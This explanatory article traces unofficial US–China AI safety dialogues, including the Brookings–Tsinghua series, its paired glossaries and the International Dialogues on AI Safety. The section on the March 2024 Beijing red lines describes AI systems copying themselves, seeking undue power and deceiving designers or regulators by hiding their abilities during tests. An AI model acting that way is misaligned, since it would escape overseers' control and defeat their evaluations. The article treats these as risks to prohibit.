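# Unofficial US–China talks on AI safety during official freezes

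## Official and unofficial talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese scientists, scholars and former officials meet regularly in private to discuss the dangers of artificial intelligence. Diplomats call such meetings Track II dialogues, as opposed to Track I talks between governments. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running one on AI and national security for seven years by the summer of 2026, according to R. David Edelman, a participant and former US official now at MIT, on the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026). Edelman said both countries worry that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or break into computer systems, and that the two powers will drift into a conflict neither wants. Officials from the two governments had met only once on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before President Donald Trump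 and President Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to set up a new dialogue.

The usual account of the unofficial talks is that they continue when the official ones freeze, and so keep a line open. That account does not separate whether scholars and scientists went on meeting while officials were not talking from whether their meetings could stand in for talks between governments. Dates and attendance lists can settle the first question. The second is harder to judge, and experienced people disagree about it. William Perry, a former US defense secretary, defined Track II as dialogue between non-officials meant to fill the gap in the official dialogue, according to *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, a page from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in such talks for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in NPR's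 *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that they can buy time and prepare the ground but do not fill the vacuum that governments leave.

### Who is in the room, and whom can they bind?

In Track I talks, officials on both sides speak for their governments, and whatever they agree commits those governments. These talks can be secret. Henry Kissinger went to Beijing in secret in the early 1970s to prepare President Nixon's visit, and Wheeler (2014) counts those trips as Track I in *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses.

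Track II talks bring together people outside government, including professors, scientists, think-tank staff, company experts, and retired generals and ambassadors. Participants can make commitments only for themselves. Joseph Montville, then a US diplomat working on the Middle East, and the psychiatrist William Davidson brought the term into use in a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*. They wanted an alternative to rigid, formal methods of conflict resolution, and they assumed that people of goodwill could ease a conflict by meeting informally. Wheeler is less optimistic about the US–China version, where participants have varied motives and members of the American delegation often disagree with one another.

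In Track 1.5 talks, a hybrid of official and unofficial talks, serving officials take part in a personal capacity, so nothing they say commits their government. In January 2024, for example, the Asia Society hosted a delegation of Chinese party and government officials in New York, led by Liu Jianchao, the minister who headed the Communist Party's International Department (Asia Society, 2024). In such a meeting, a minister can explain and listen but cannot give the undertakings he could give in a formal negotiation. Track 1.5 talks have since taken up AI, which was on the agenda when Chinese government agencies and think tanks met American participants in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

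Wheeler concedes that no firm rule separates Track 1.5 from Track II talks. A meeting with one or two officials in the back row often keeps the Track II label. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency began funding nuclear talks with Chinese experts in Beijing in 2004 and later funded a related series in Hawaii. Both series started as Track II, but Track 1.5 became the more accurate label as more American officials joined.

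Delegations at the same Track II meeting can also differ in how closely they are tied to their governments. Wheeler found that the Chinese institutions in the nuclear talks all had some tie to the country's national security organisations, and American participants reported that their counterparts held coordination sessions beforehand. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, expect the same pattern in AI, where Chinese universities and companies work under stronger political influence than American ones. They give the example of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a leading developer of AI models that is funded by the central and municipal governments and has, they argue, no real American equivalent. An American professor at a Track II meeting therefore usually gives a personal view, while a Chinese professor may be relaying an official view or may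 have less freedom to depart from it. Chinese participants may reveal more about their government's thinking, but they are no more able to make commitments on its behalf.

Governments sometimes use Track II dialogues as back channels, to pass a message or test a proposal without making it official. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, told NPR that Washington did this after August 2022, when it wanted military contacts restored. A dialogue becomes a back channel only when a government uses it this way.

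### How a Track II meeting runs

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, has convened economists and business leaders from both countries twice a year since 2010. It describes the rounds in unusual detail in *U.S.-China Track II Economic Dialogue*. The meetings are mostly about trade and growth, but their procedure is typical of unofficial talks. Each country has its own convenor. The Chinese convenor was for many years an economics centre at Peking University and is now the Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance. A former senior official leads each delegation. In April 2026 the leaders were Charlene Barshefsky, a former US Trade Representative who chairs the National Committee, and Tu Guangshao, a former deputy mayor of Shanghai. Seventeen Americans and ten Chinese attended the two-day round in July 2025.

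A dialogue can fail because of who funds it. Guest and colleagues cite the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed nuclear arms from 1957 onwards. Cyrus Eaton provided much of the money, and the conferences lost standing in the United States because many Americans thought he was soft on communism. Guest and colleagues advise organisers of AI talks to look for non-partisan foundations with no known stance for or against either country. Governments also fund such talks, as the Pentagon did with the nuclear dialogues. This gives the sponsor an interest in the results without making its delegates official.

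The meetings alternate between large sessions, small groups and long meals. Interpreters usually cover the sessions but not the dinners, and Wheeler describes language as a constant problem because most of the Americans speak no Chinese. Participants at an October 2025 dialogue on the digital economy in Beijing also observed that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so two delegations can agree to discuss AI safety and mean different things by it.

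The Chatham House rule normally applies, so participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Guest and colleagues recommend the rule for AI meetings and suggest that organisers also consider keeping some names off the public list, because attendance alone can hurt a career. They do not think organisers could or should hide the list from governments. AI experts who explain how to make a system safer may also explain how to make it more capable, a difficulty that economists rarely face. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, therefore identify subjects that carry little risk of leaks, such as testing regimes, national regulation and red lines, meaning things that AI systems must never do.

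Most dialogue series produce a text. The October 2025 meeting ended with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). Its participants agreed that neither country should launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They also called for a high-level dialogue between leading laboratories and safety experts on "loss of control", the scenario in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Despite its title, the text is advice from former officials, academics and industry figures, not an official commitment, and either government may ignore it.

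After the last session, the economists send their notes to agencies in both capitals to get the governments' attention. When they have met in New York, the Chinese delegation goes on to Washington to see officials at the State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the National Security Council. After a session in Beijing, the Americans usually visit the foreign ministry, the central bank and the state planning agency. The United States Institute of Peace's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* argues that unofficial talks succeed most when they are connected to the policy process in this way. Edelman sees an advantage in keeping the connection loose, because governments retain "total deniability" and can take up an idea or drop it.

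Much of the value of unofficial talks is lost after the meetings. American participants told Wheeler that a major weakness was poor follow-up, both from one round to the next and from ideas to government action. No office in Washington keeps track of all the meetings. One survey counted 269 separate Track II series across the Asia-Pacific in 2008, on subjects from disaster relief to human rights.

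### What froze, and when

On 5 August 2022 Beijing retaliated for a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. The list is in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), and it has eight items. China cancelled three sets of military talks:

- a talk between theater commanders, the officers in charge of each side's forces in a region;
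- the Defense Policy Coordination Talks;
- meetings under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement.

China also suspended cooperation on returning illegal immigrants, legal assistance in criminal cases, transnational crime and drugs, as well as the two countries' talks on climate change.

The talks suspended in 2022 did not include AI because there was no official AI dialogue to suspend. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* records that the two presidents endorsed creating one only on 15 November 2023. People who say that unofficial AI talks continued through the 2022 freeze are therefore referring to a freeze in military, law-enforcement and climate contacts.

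In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing hours before departure because a Chinese balloon was drifting over the United States (DW, *Blinken postpones China trip over suspected spy balloon*, 2023). After American forces shot the balloon down, China rebuffed US efforts to restore military contact (The Washington Times, 2023). That November, Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed to resume military talks and counternarcotics work and to discuss the risks of advanced AI in government talks (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2023).

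The pandemic makes it harder to interpret who kept meeting in these fifteen months. The National Committee's economists met by video from July 2020 to July 2022 and resumed meeting in person in New York in January 2023, five months into the freeze. Travel rules explain that timing better than politics does.

The second break looks quite different because neither government formally suspended the official AI dialogue. It met in Geneva in May 2024, and that August Wang Yi, China's senior diplomat, and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, agreed to arrange a second round, according to the Chinese readout translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. No second round followed. In the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, published after the May 2026 summit, analysts call this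 a two-year freeze on direct engagement over AI safety. "Freeze" fairly describes the result, but the dialogue lapsed. A formal suspension would have made clear who ended the talks, when and over what grievance, and so roughly what it would take to restart them. Because the talks lapsed, neither government has to explain why they stopped.

The dates also rule out the tariff fight of Trump's second term as the original cause of the silence on AI, though the fight may have prolonged it. Geneva was the only meeting under Biden, and the tariff fight did not begin until 2025.

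Trade officials, meanwhile, talked often, with one visible gap in spring 2025. By April the American tariff on Chinese goods stood at 145%, and China had raised its own additional tariffs to 125%, according to the World Economic Forum's timeline. On 24 April China's commerce ministry denied Trump's claim that negotiations were under way, as Fortune (2025) reported. Less than three weeks later the two sides met in Geneva, cut the tariffs for 90 days and set up a standing mechanism for further talks. The White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States and China on Trade Negotiations* names Vice Premier He Lifeng as the representative for China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer as the representatives for the United States.

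That mechanism kept officials meeting, in London in June, Stockholm in July and Madrid in September, according to the Oman Observer's *Timeline-Trump's trade war with China in 2025*. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) confirms that the July round took place under the Geneva arrangement. Fortune (2025) covered further talks in Malaysia in October. On 30 October, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce that suspended new mineral export curbs and port fees for a year, Caixin Global (2025) reported.

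| Period | Subject | What happened to official talks | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 to November 2023 | Military | China cancelled three sets of talks on 5 August 2022 | Leaders agreed to resume them, 15 November 2023 |
| | Drugs | China suspended cooperation on 5 August 2022 | Leaders welcomed its resumption, 15 November 2023 |
| | Climate | China suspended talks on 5 August 2022 | Envoys were talking again by November 2023 |
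| | Migrant returns, legal assistance, transnational crime | China suspended cooperation on 5 August 2022 | Migrant returns and law enforcement were under way again by August 2024 |
| | AI | No official dialogue existed | Leaders agreed to begin talks, 15 November 2023 |
| May 2024 to May 2026 | AI | Lapsed after one meeting in Geneva, with no announced suspension | Leaders agreed on a new dialogue, May 2026 |
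| | Trade, during the 2025 tariff fight | China denied on 24 April 2025 that any negotiations were under way | Regular rounds from May 2025, then the Busan summit on 30 October |

As the table shows, there were no official AI talks between August 2022 and November 2023 for unofficial talks to replace, so the only question for that period is whether unofficial talks helped start an official dialogue. Military Track II talks could act as substitutes because official military channels had existed and were cancelled. For AI, the proper test of substitution is the two years after May 2024. Participants in the October 2025 digital economy dialogue thought Track II was already substituting for official talks, describing it as often "the only functioning venue" for issues that official talks were not addressing. They had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the description would have been wrong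 for tariffs, since the two presidents met in Busan that same week. For AI risk it was close to accurate, at least as a statement about who was still meeting.

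## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and national security, 2019 to 2026

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) convene the dialogue in which Edelman takes part. It began in October 2019 and continued through both breaks in official contact, so it is the best test of whether unofficial AI talks could outlast them. The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a report by members of the Chinese team.

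Yaqi Li's 2026 essay for China Focus, *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, gives a lower count of twelve rounds, with nearly 40 experts. The thirteenth and fourteenth rounds had both taken place before the essay came out. Li cites two documents from spring 2024, when the teams had met only nine times. The attendance figure is closer to CISS's reports, which usually gave more than 30 people, and over 40 at the fourteenth round.

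### Who started it, who pays and who comes

At a Brookings webinar in January 2025, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, CISS deputy director Xiao Qian described how the dialogue began. Tsinghua held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum in July 2019. Afterwards, Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, about starting a bilateral dialogue. The teams met in Beijing that October, with Fu leading the Chinese side and John Allen, a retired general who was then president of Brookings, leading the American side. Colin Kahl, an under secretary of defense in the Biden administration, later took over from Allen.

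Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue at Brookings, said the founders feared an arms race. AI systems had just begun to beat the best human Go players, and people in both capitals were talking about a race, but the two countries had almost no contact on AI. The founders worried that each country might misread what the other was building and build more in response. Meserole was also thinking of nuclear weapons norms, which had begun between the United States and the Soviet Union and then spread to other countries, so bilateral talks seemed a better place to start than global ones.

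The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation have funded the work. Ryan Hass, who leads the American project team, and Kahl confirmed this for Brookings in April 2024. Minderoo is the foundation of Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, who opened the 2025 webinar with a plea for "no harm to citizens" in war. Li contrasts this private money with government funding. That seems fair for the American side but may be too simple for the Chinese side, because Noema's *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts* lists CISS among the sponsors, and Tsinghua is a state university.

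The American team draws on think tanks, universities and industry. Michael Sellitto, head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic, moderated a session in 2023, and a researcher from the Pentagon's National Defense University moderated another in 2024. The Chinese team has closer military ties. Zhu Qichao of the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology was its project lead for several years. The team list in CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) includes two retired senior colonels and ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

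Both think tanks also invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). The line between Track II and Track 1.5 is blurred, and the observers bring the meetings close to it. But the convenors call the dialogue Track II, and none of its participants negotiates for a state.

### Fourteen rounds, one of them undated

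CISS (2022) dated the first six rounds, and CISS and Brookings between them dated every later one except the seventh.

| Official contact at the time | Round | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the freeze of August 2022 | 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing |
| | 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich |
| | 3 | 31 October 2020 | Online |
| | 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online |
| | 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online |
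| | 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online |
| Uncertain | 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Not recorded |
| Freeze in military and other talks | 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan |
| Leaders had agreed to start AI talks | 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich |
| Official AI dialogue lapsed after one meeting | 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali |
| | 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice |
| | 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich |
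| | 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai |
| | 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich |

The Milan round is the only one that certainly fell between August 2022 and November 2023. It took place in person, less than seven weeks before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. CISS (2023) reported more than 30 participants and guests.

The seventh round probably also took place during the freeze, but the public record does not prove it. The sixth round was in April 2022, and CISS reported in August 2023 that seven had taken place, so the seventh fell somewhere in those sixteen months. The first four months came before Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, but rounds were usually about half a year apart, which would put the seventh during the freeze.

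Apart from that round, every contact with a known date comes from the last fourteen weeks of the freeze. A working group on terminology met by video on 10 August and 19 September 2023, and then the full teams met in Milan. In the twelve months before those weeks, which include the balloon episode of February 2023, the only known meeting that could have taken place is the undated seventh round. Li writes that the dialogue survived the Taiwan Strait crisis. It did still exist afterwards, but there is little evidence that the teams met at the worst moments.

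Although the dialogue has held 14 rounds, the full group did not meet during the worst months of the 2025 tariff fight. The teams met in Munich in February, before American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145%, and in Dubai in November, two weeks after Trump and Xi agreed their truce in Busan. CISS numbers these meetings as rounds 12 and 13, so no full round took place between them, though smaller groups may have talked online.

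Xiao and Zhu wrote that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even at the lowest point in relations, but only three rounds, the sixth through eighth, took place in 2022 and 2023 combined. Most intervals between rounds were three to six months. The longer ones were eight and a half months at the start of the pandemic, nine months during the tariff fight, and at least nine months on one or both sides of the undated seventh round. The dialogue continued through both official freezes but slowed during each.

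The dates alone do not show why. Pandemic travel rules may explain part of the earlier delay, although the teams had already met by video. Xiao said at the 2025 webinar that politics had an effect and that dialogue became harder as sanctions increased.

The lapse in official AI talks is the clearer example of the unofficial dialogue continuing through a freeze. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams held five rounds on AI and national security between May 2024, when the two governments held their only official AI meeting, and May 2026, when their leaders agreed to restart the official dialogue.

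### Memos, invented crises and military AI

The founders kept the meetings quiet at first. The two teams released preliminary findings in December 2020, fourteen months after the meetings began. Meserole said the privacy took pressure off the conversation, and that the dinners and side talks at the first in-person meetings helped the group keep going through the online rounds that followed.

In the early rounds each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the most useful were those on the ways AI systems fail. If Americans believe that Chinese engineers do not understand how unreliable military AI can be, they will expect China to deploy it early and carelessly, and they will be tempted to skip safety work themselves to keep up. Chinese planners can reason the same way about Americans. The memos countered this reasoning by showing each team that the other knew how AI systems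 fail, but they did not prove that either military would act on that knowledge.

The teams also worked through hypothetical crises. At the fifth round, according to CISS, they discussed five scenarios in which autonomous systems and AI contributed to an escalation. At the sixth, they used scenarios to look for rules on lethal autonomous weapons and concluded that they would have to agree on those rules before discussing confidence-building measures, the practical steps rivals take to reassure each other.

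Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the scenarios. Schneider wrote them so that readers could not tell whether China or the United States had caused the accident, which let participants ask how to contain it without first defending their own country. Some of the first scenarios involved AI and nuclear weapons, and Schneider was surprised that the group could discuss them.

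Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side, trying to stop a conventional war from escalating after an AI error. The two teams took turns writing the scenarios, so each could see which dangers the other chose to raise. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar on the Chinese team, came away thinking that AI would give commanders better information faster, but also create new uncertainties that could escalate a conflict.

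By spring 2024 the experts had agreed that AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, in particular the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. They also agreed that such weapons need appropriate human oversight or control, and that a human must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two presidents endorsed the nuclear principle that November. The other positions are broad, and participants noted at the sixth round that the hard part is how each side interprets compliance with the law and who is responsible for violations.

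More detailed proposals have come from individual members. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and other members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. In the June 2026 report, Sun Chenghao of CISS proposed that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons, and that Track II meetings begin deciding which ones. Sun considered a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and instead suggested going through deployment and launch decisions step by step to find where AI would be too dangerous.

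Since 2023 the agenda has moved from weapons towards the AI systems themselves. In Milan the teams added large language models to their military scenarios. CISS (2024) reported that the Venice round covered catastrophic risks from advanced AI and machine-generated disinformation. According to CISS (2025), the experts in Dubai discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently. CISS (2026) reported that by February 2026 they were comparing ways to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions so that people do not lose control of them.

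Participants working on this agenda disagree about how far AI will advance. At the 2025 webinar, Hass observed that the Chinese participants were more doubtful than the Americans that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive soon or at all. AGI usually means AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board. Lu thought the existing technical path would not lead to it. Xiao added that Chinese scientists were debating the same question among themselves, so the disagreement was not simply between the two countries. Schneider thought the important question was when national leaders would come to believe a system was that capable, because they might then let it make decisions about war.

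### Two glossaries, side by side

The most tangible product is a pair of glossaries, one by Americans and one by Chinese experts, so readers can compare the two definitions of a term. Xiao said the teams took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

The CISS team proposed 64 terms and the Brookings team 42. CISS (2023) reported that by September 2023 the working group was discussing 25 terms that appeared on both lists. Xiao and Zhu later called these 25 a consensus, but the teams probably agreed more on which terms to define than on what they mean. Hass and Kahl explained that the teams had chosen not to look for a shared definition of each term, and had compared what their own governments' agencies had published.

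Brookings published its *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* on 30 August 2024. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The Chinese half began with CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

The entries on autonomous weapons show why two definitions are more useful than one. The American team took its definition from a Pentagon directive, which covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly includes systems that a supervising operator can override. The Chinese team used a paper that China submitted to United Nations arms talks in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have at least five features:

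- they are lethal;
- no human intervenes at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop them once they start;
- they kill regardless of conditions or targets;
- they learn and change beyond what people can predict.

China proposes to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons and regulate acceptable ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can intervene at any time.

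In the American glossary, a drone that finds and attacks vehicles on its own is an autonomous weapon, even if an operator watches and can call it off. In the Chinese glossary, the same drone cannot be an unacceptable weapon, because someone can stop it. If two negotiators agreed to "prohibit autonomous weapons" without comparing definitions, the American could think the deal covered the drone, while the Chinese negotiator thought it covered only machines with all five features in the Chinese definition, which few armies would want anyway. When China fielded the drone, American officials would see cheating and Chinese officials would see a false accusation. Having both definitions on paper lets negotiators find this gap before they sign.

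The Chinese entry is also partly a negotiating position, because it proposes which machines the law should allow, whereas the American entry describes what a machine can do.

The two teams defined "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons, differently. The American team used a definition from the American scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. It requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon and to know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. It also requires a well-tested weapon and proper training. The Chinese team noted that the phrase is not an official military term, and took it to mean that a human, rather than sensors or software, confirms critical steps such as verifying the target and approving the strike.

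A well-informed commander who launches a tested missile and lets it pick its target among enemy ships might meet the American standard, but would fail the Chinese one unless a person confirmed the target before impact. The Chinese wording is stricter here, though the entries on autonomous weapons might suggest the opposite. Two officials who both endorsed meaningful human control could therefore be endorsing different rules for the same missile.

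Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who works on the glossary, told the 2025 webinar that comparing definitions of this term had helped the teams see how their views of risk differed. The American team could mostly quote published Pentagon documents for its definitions. The Chinese team quoted a military dictionary, national technical standards and the 2022 paper, and for "intelligent weapons" it compiled an entry from two decades of Chinese scholarship. Schneider had pointed to the same imbalance at the webinar, saying that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

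Neither glossary is binding. The American team wrote that its definitions are not official and that government policy will supersede them. Li calls the glossary more technically precise than anything the US government has produced on AI terminology, which is hard to reconcile with how many of its definitions come from the US government. Li's examples include "frontier model", which has no entry in the American half. Li more convincingly points out that there is no mechanism for bringing the definitions into the work of the federal agency that sets technical standards.

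### Two accounts of how it works

Hass and Edelman gave the American view on the Brookings podcast in July 2026. Hass described progress as "very jagged", with some rounds that seem to achieve nothing and then several things moving at once. The glossary's history fits that description. The teams were already comparing definitions in October 2021 but published no final entries until August 2024. Nine more American terms followed within seven months, then only one in the next ten months, which included the tariff fight.

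Edelman said that the dialogue rests on mutual interest. Neither government trusts the other on these issues, but their shared fears give both a reason to keep talking. Edelman compared this with the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could discuss some security questions because both wanted stability.

Hass, who has worked in government, said he still hears doubts there about what people outside office can contribute. Edelman answered that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies and rely on outsiders to do that work. He added that a Track II group can claim to offer better ideas than would otherwise be available, but never more access than official negotiators have. Both men have an interest in the dialogue's reputation, so the limits they admit are more persuasive than the benefits they describe.

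The Chinese account also describes difficulties. Xiao and Zhu wrote in April 2024 that discussions had "progressed haltingly" because of strategic differences and declining trust, and that military confrontation and technological competition had made confidence-building measures harder to design. They reported that the two teams still disagreed about where autonomy ends and intelligence begins, which directly affects any attempt to classify weapons.

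The dialogue may have produced trust among its participants without producing much between the two governments. Xiao said in 2025 that the project had achieved its original aim of building understanding and trust among the experts, and Meserole also described a high-trust setting. Both were talking about a few dozen people who had known one another for years. Edelman's account seems to conflict with theirs because it concerns trust between the two governments.

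In the June 2026 report, Sun described Track II as a supplementary channel that keeps communication going and builds expert agreement that can "eventually support official talks". The teams tried to provide such support at the Bali round in June 2024, one month after the first official AI meeting. CISS (2024) reported that they spent a whole session on the official dialogue and concluded that it should focus on shared concerns and bring in more technical specialists. Their advice was meant for a second official round, but none took place while the dialogue lapsed.

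## The International Dialogues on AI Safety, 2023 to 2026

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams consist mostly of security scholars and former officials who came to AI through work on weapons, whereas the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) were started by computer scientists who feared that people could lose control of the technology. Four of them, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University, have both won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

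Of the four, only Russell works in the United States. IDAIS brings together Chinese and Western scientists, and Canadians and Britons have been about as prominent in it as Americans. It is therefore only loosely an unofficial US–China channel, although Americans and Chinese have met at every round.

### How a meeting works

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, develop the first meeting. They then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has run the series since, first as a project of FAR.AI and from late 2024 as an independent organisation, according to FAR.AI's page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Heide also co-wrote Guest and colleagues' guide for organisers. It came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement, so it is good evidence of the organisers' aims.

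Guest and colleagues recommended publishing a readout after each meeting, so that each country would know that experts in the other were worried too. They also suggested inviting people from third countries, so that participants would be less inclined to see a contest between the United States and China, and not dwelling on military uses of AI, because national security brings out rivalry. IDAIS has largely followed this advice, while the Brookings–Tsinghua teams built many of their sessions around military crises. Guest and colleagues also preferred neutral places such as Singapore or Switzerland, but IDAIS has met twice in China and never in the United States.

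A meeting lasts two to four days and starts with technical and governance sessions. In Venice these covered early-warning thresholds, government AI safety institutes, international governance and ways to verify claims about AI systems. The participants then write a consensus statement, sign it in their own names and publish it in English and Chinese. Afterwards they present it to officials or executives. IDAIS describes this order for the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai meetings.

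| Dates | Place | Partners | Official US–China contact at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | CHAI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Freeze in military and other talks, which began to ease on 15 November |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Leaders had agreed to start AI talks |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | Berggruen Institute | Official AI dialogue had met once, and a second round was expected |
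| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Official AI dialogue had lapsed; trade officials were meeting under a tariff truce |
| 17–19 April 2026 | London | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Official AI dialogue still lapsed; leaders agreed a month later to restart it |

### Ditchley Park, October 2023

The first International Dialogue on AI Safety ran from 18 to 20 October 2023, according to Tsinghua University's *Dean Ya-Qin Zhang Jointly Convened the International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). IDAIS and FAR.AI both wrongly list it under 31 October, the date of CHAI's press release *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), which placed the meeting "earlier this month". *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay by Berggruen Institute co-founder Gardels, wrongly places the meeting at Bletchley Park,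 where the British government held its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November.

More than 20 scientists and governance experts attended, and some signed the statement. CHAI published 19 names, including four people at Chinese institutions: Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and HongJiang Zhang, who chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

The signatories wrote that AI may threaten human existence in the coming decades. They asked governments to monitor large data centres, make leading developers submit to outside audits, and require registration of any model above a certain capability, including open-source copies. They also wanted governments to define red lines and shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies, but they had not yet said what the red lines should be. They said AI developers should spend at least a third of their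 research budgets on safety.

The organisers did not record briefing any officials. They published the statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit, where China took part and signed the final declaration, according to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Chinese officials were therefore discussing AI in an international forum less than two weeks after Ditchley.

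This was the only IDAIS meeting held during the 2022–2023 freeze, and it came less than four weeks before Biden and Xi met in Woodside. IDAIS did not exist during the worst months of the freeze, so it is not evidence that scientists kept talking through them.

### Five red lines in Beijing, March 2024

The second meeting took place in a hotel beside Beijing's Summer Palace. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the developer whose public funding Guest and colleagues had singled out, co-hosted it. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who later received the Nobel Prize in Physics; Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who helped start the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue; the chief executive of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer of large models; and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

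The signatories proposed five red lines, which they described as a partial list. The text is in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024):

- **Replication and improvement.** No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a new system at least as capable, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- **Power.** No system should act to increase its power and influence unduly.
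- **Weapons.** No system should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction or break the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception.** No system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines.

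The other four lines depend on the line on deception, because regulators learn what a system can do largely by testing it, and a system that could hide its abilities would pass the tests.

The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid abilities, which engineers can look for before release. The line on power forbids conduct, which is harder to enforce because no laboratory test can prove that a system will never seek power once people are using it. Two governments could also accept the same list and still disagree about when help with a weapon becomes "substantial" or an increase in power becomes "undue". The signatories knew this, and asked for methods to turn the lines into working tests before any system came close to crossing them.

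They also sketched how countries could enforce the lines. Each government would register models and training runs above a threshold of computing power or capability, so that it knew who was building what. Regulators would adopt requirements aligned across countries, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the common standard. Countries that failed would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross a line. The scheme depends on Washington and Beijing both submitting to the audit, which nobody at the meeting could commit them to.

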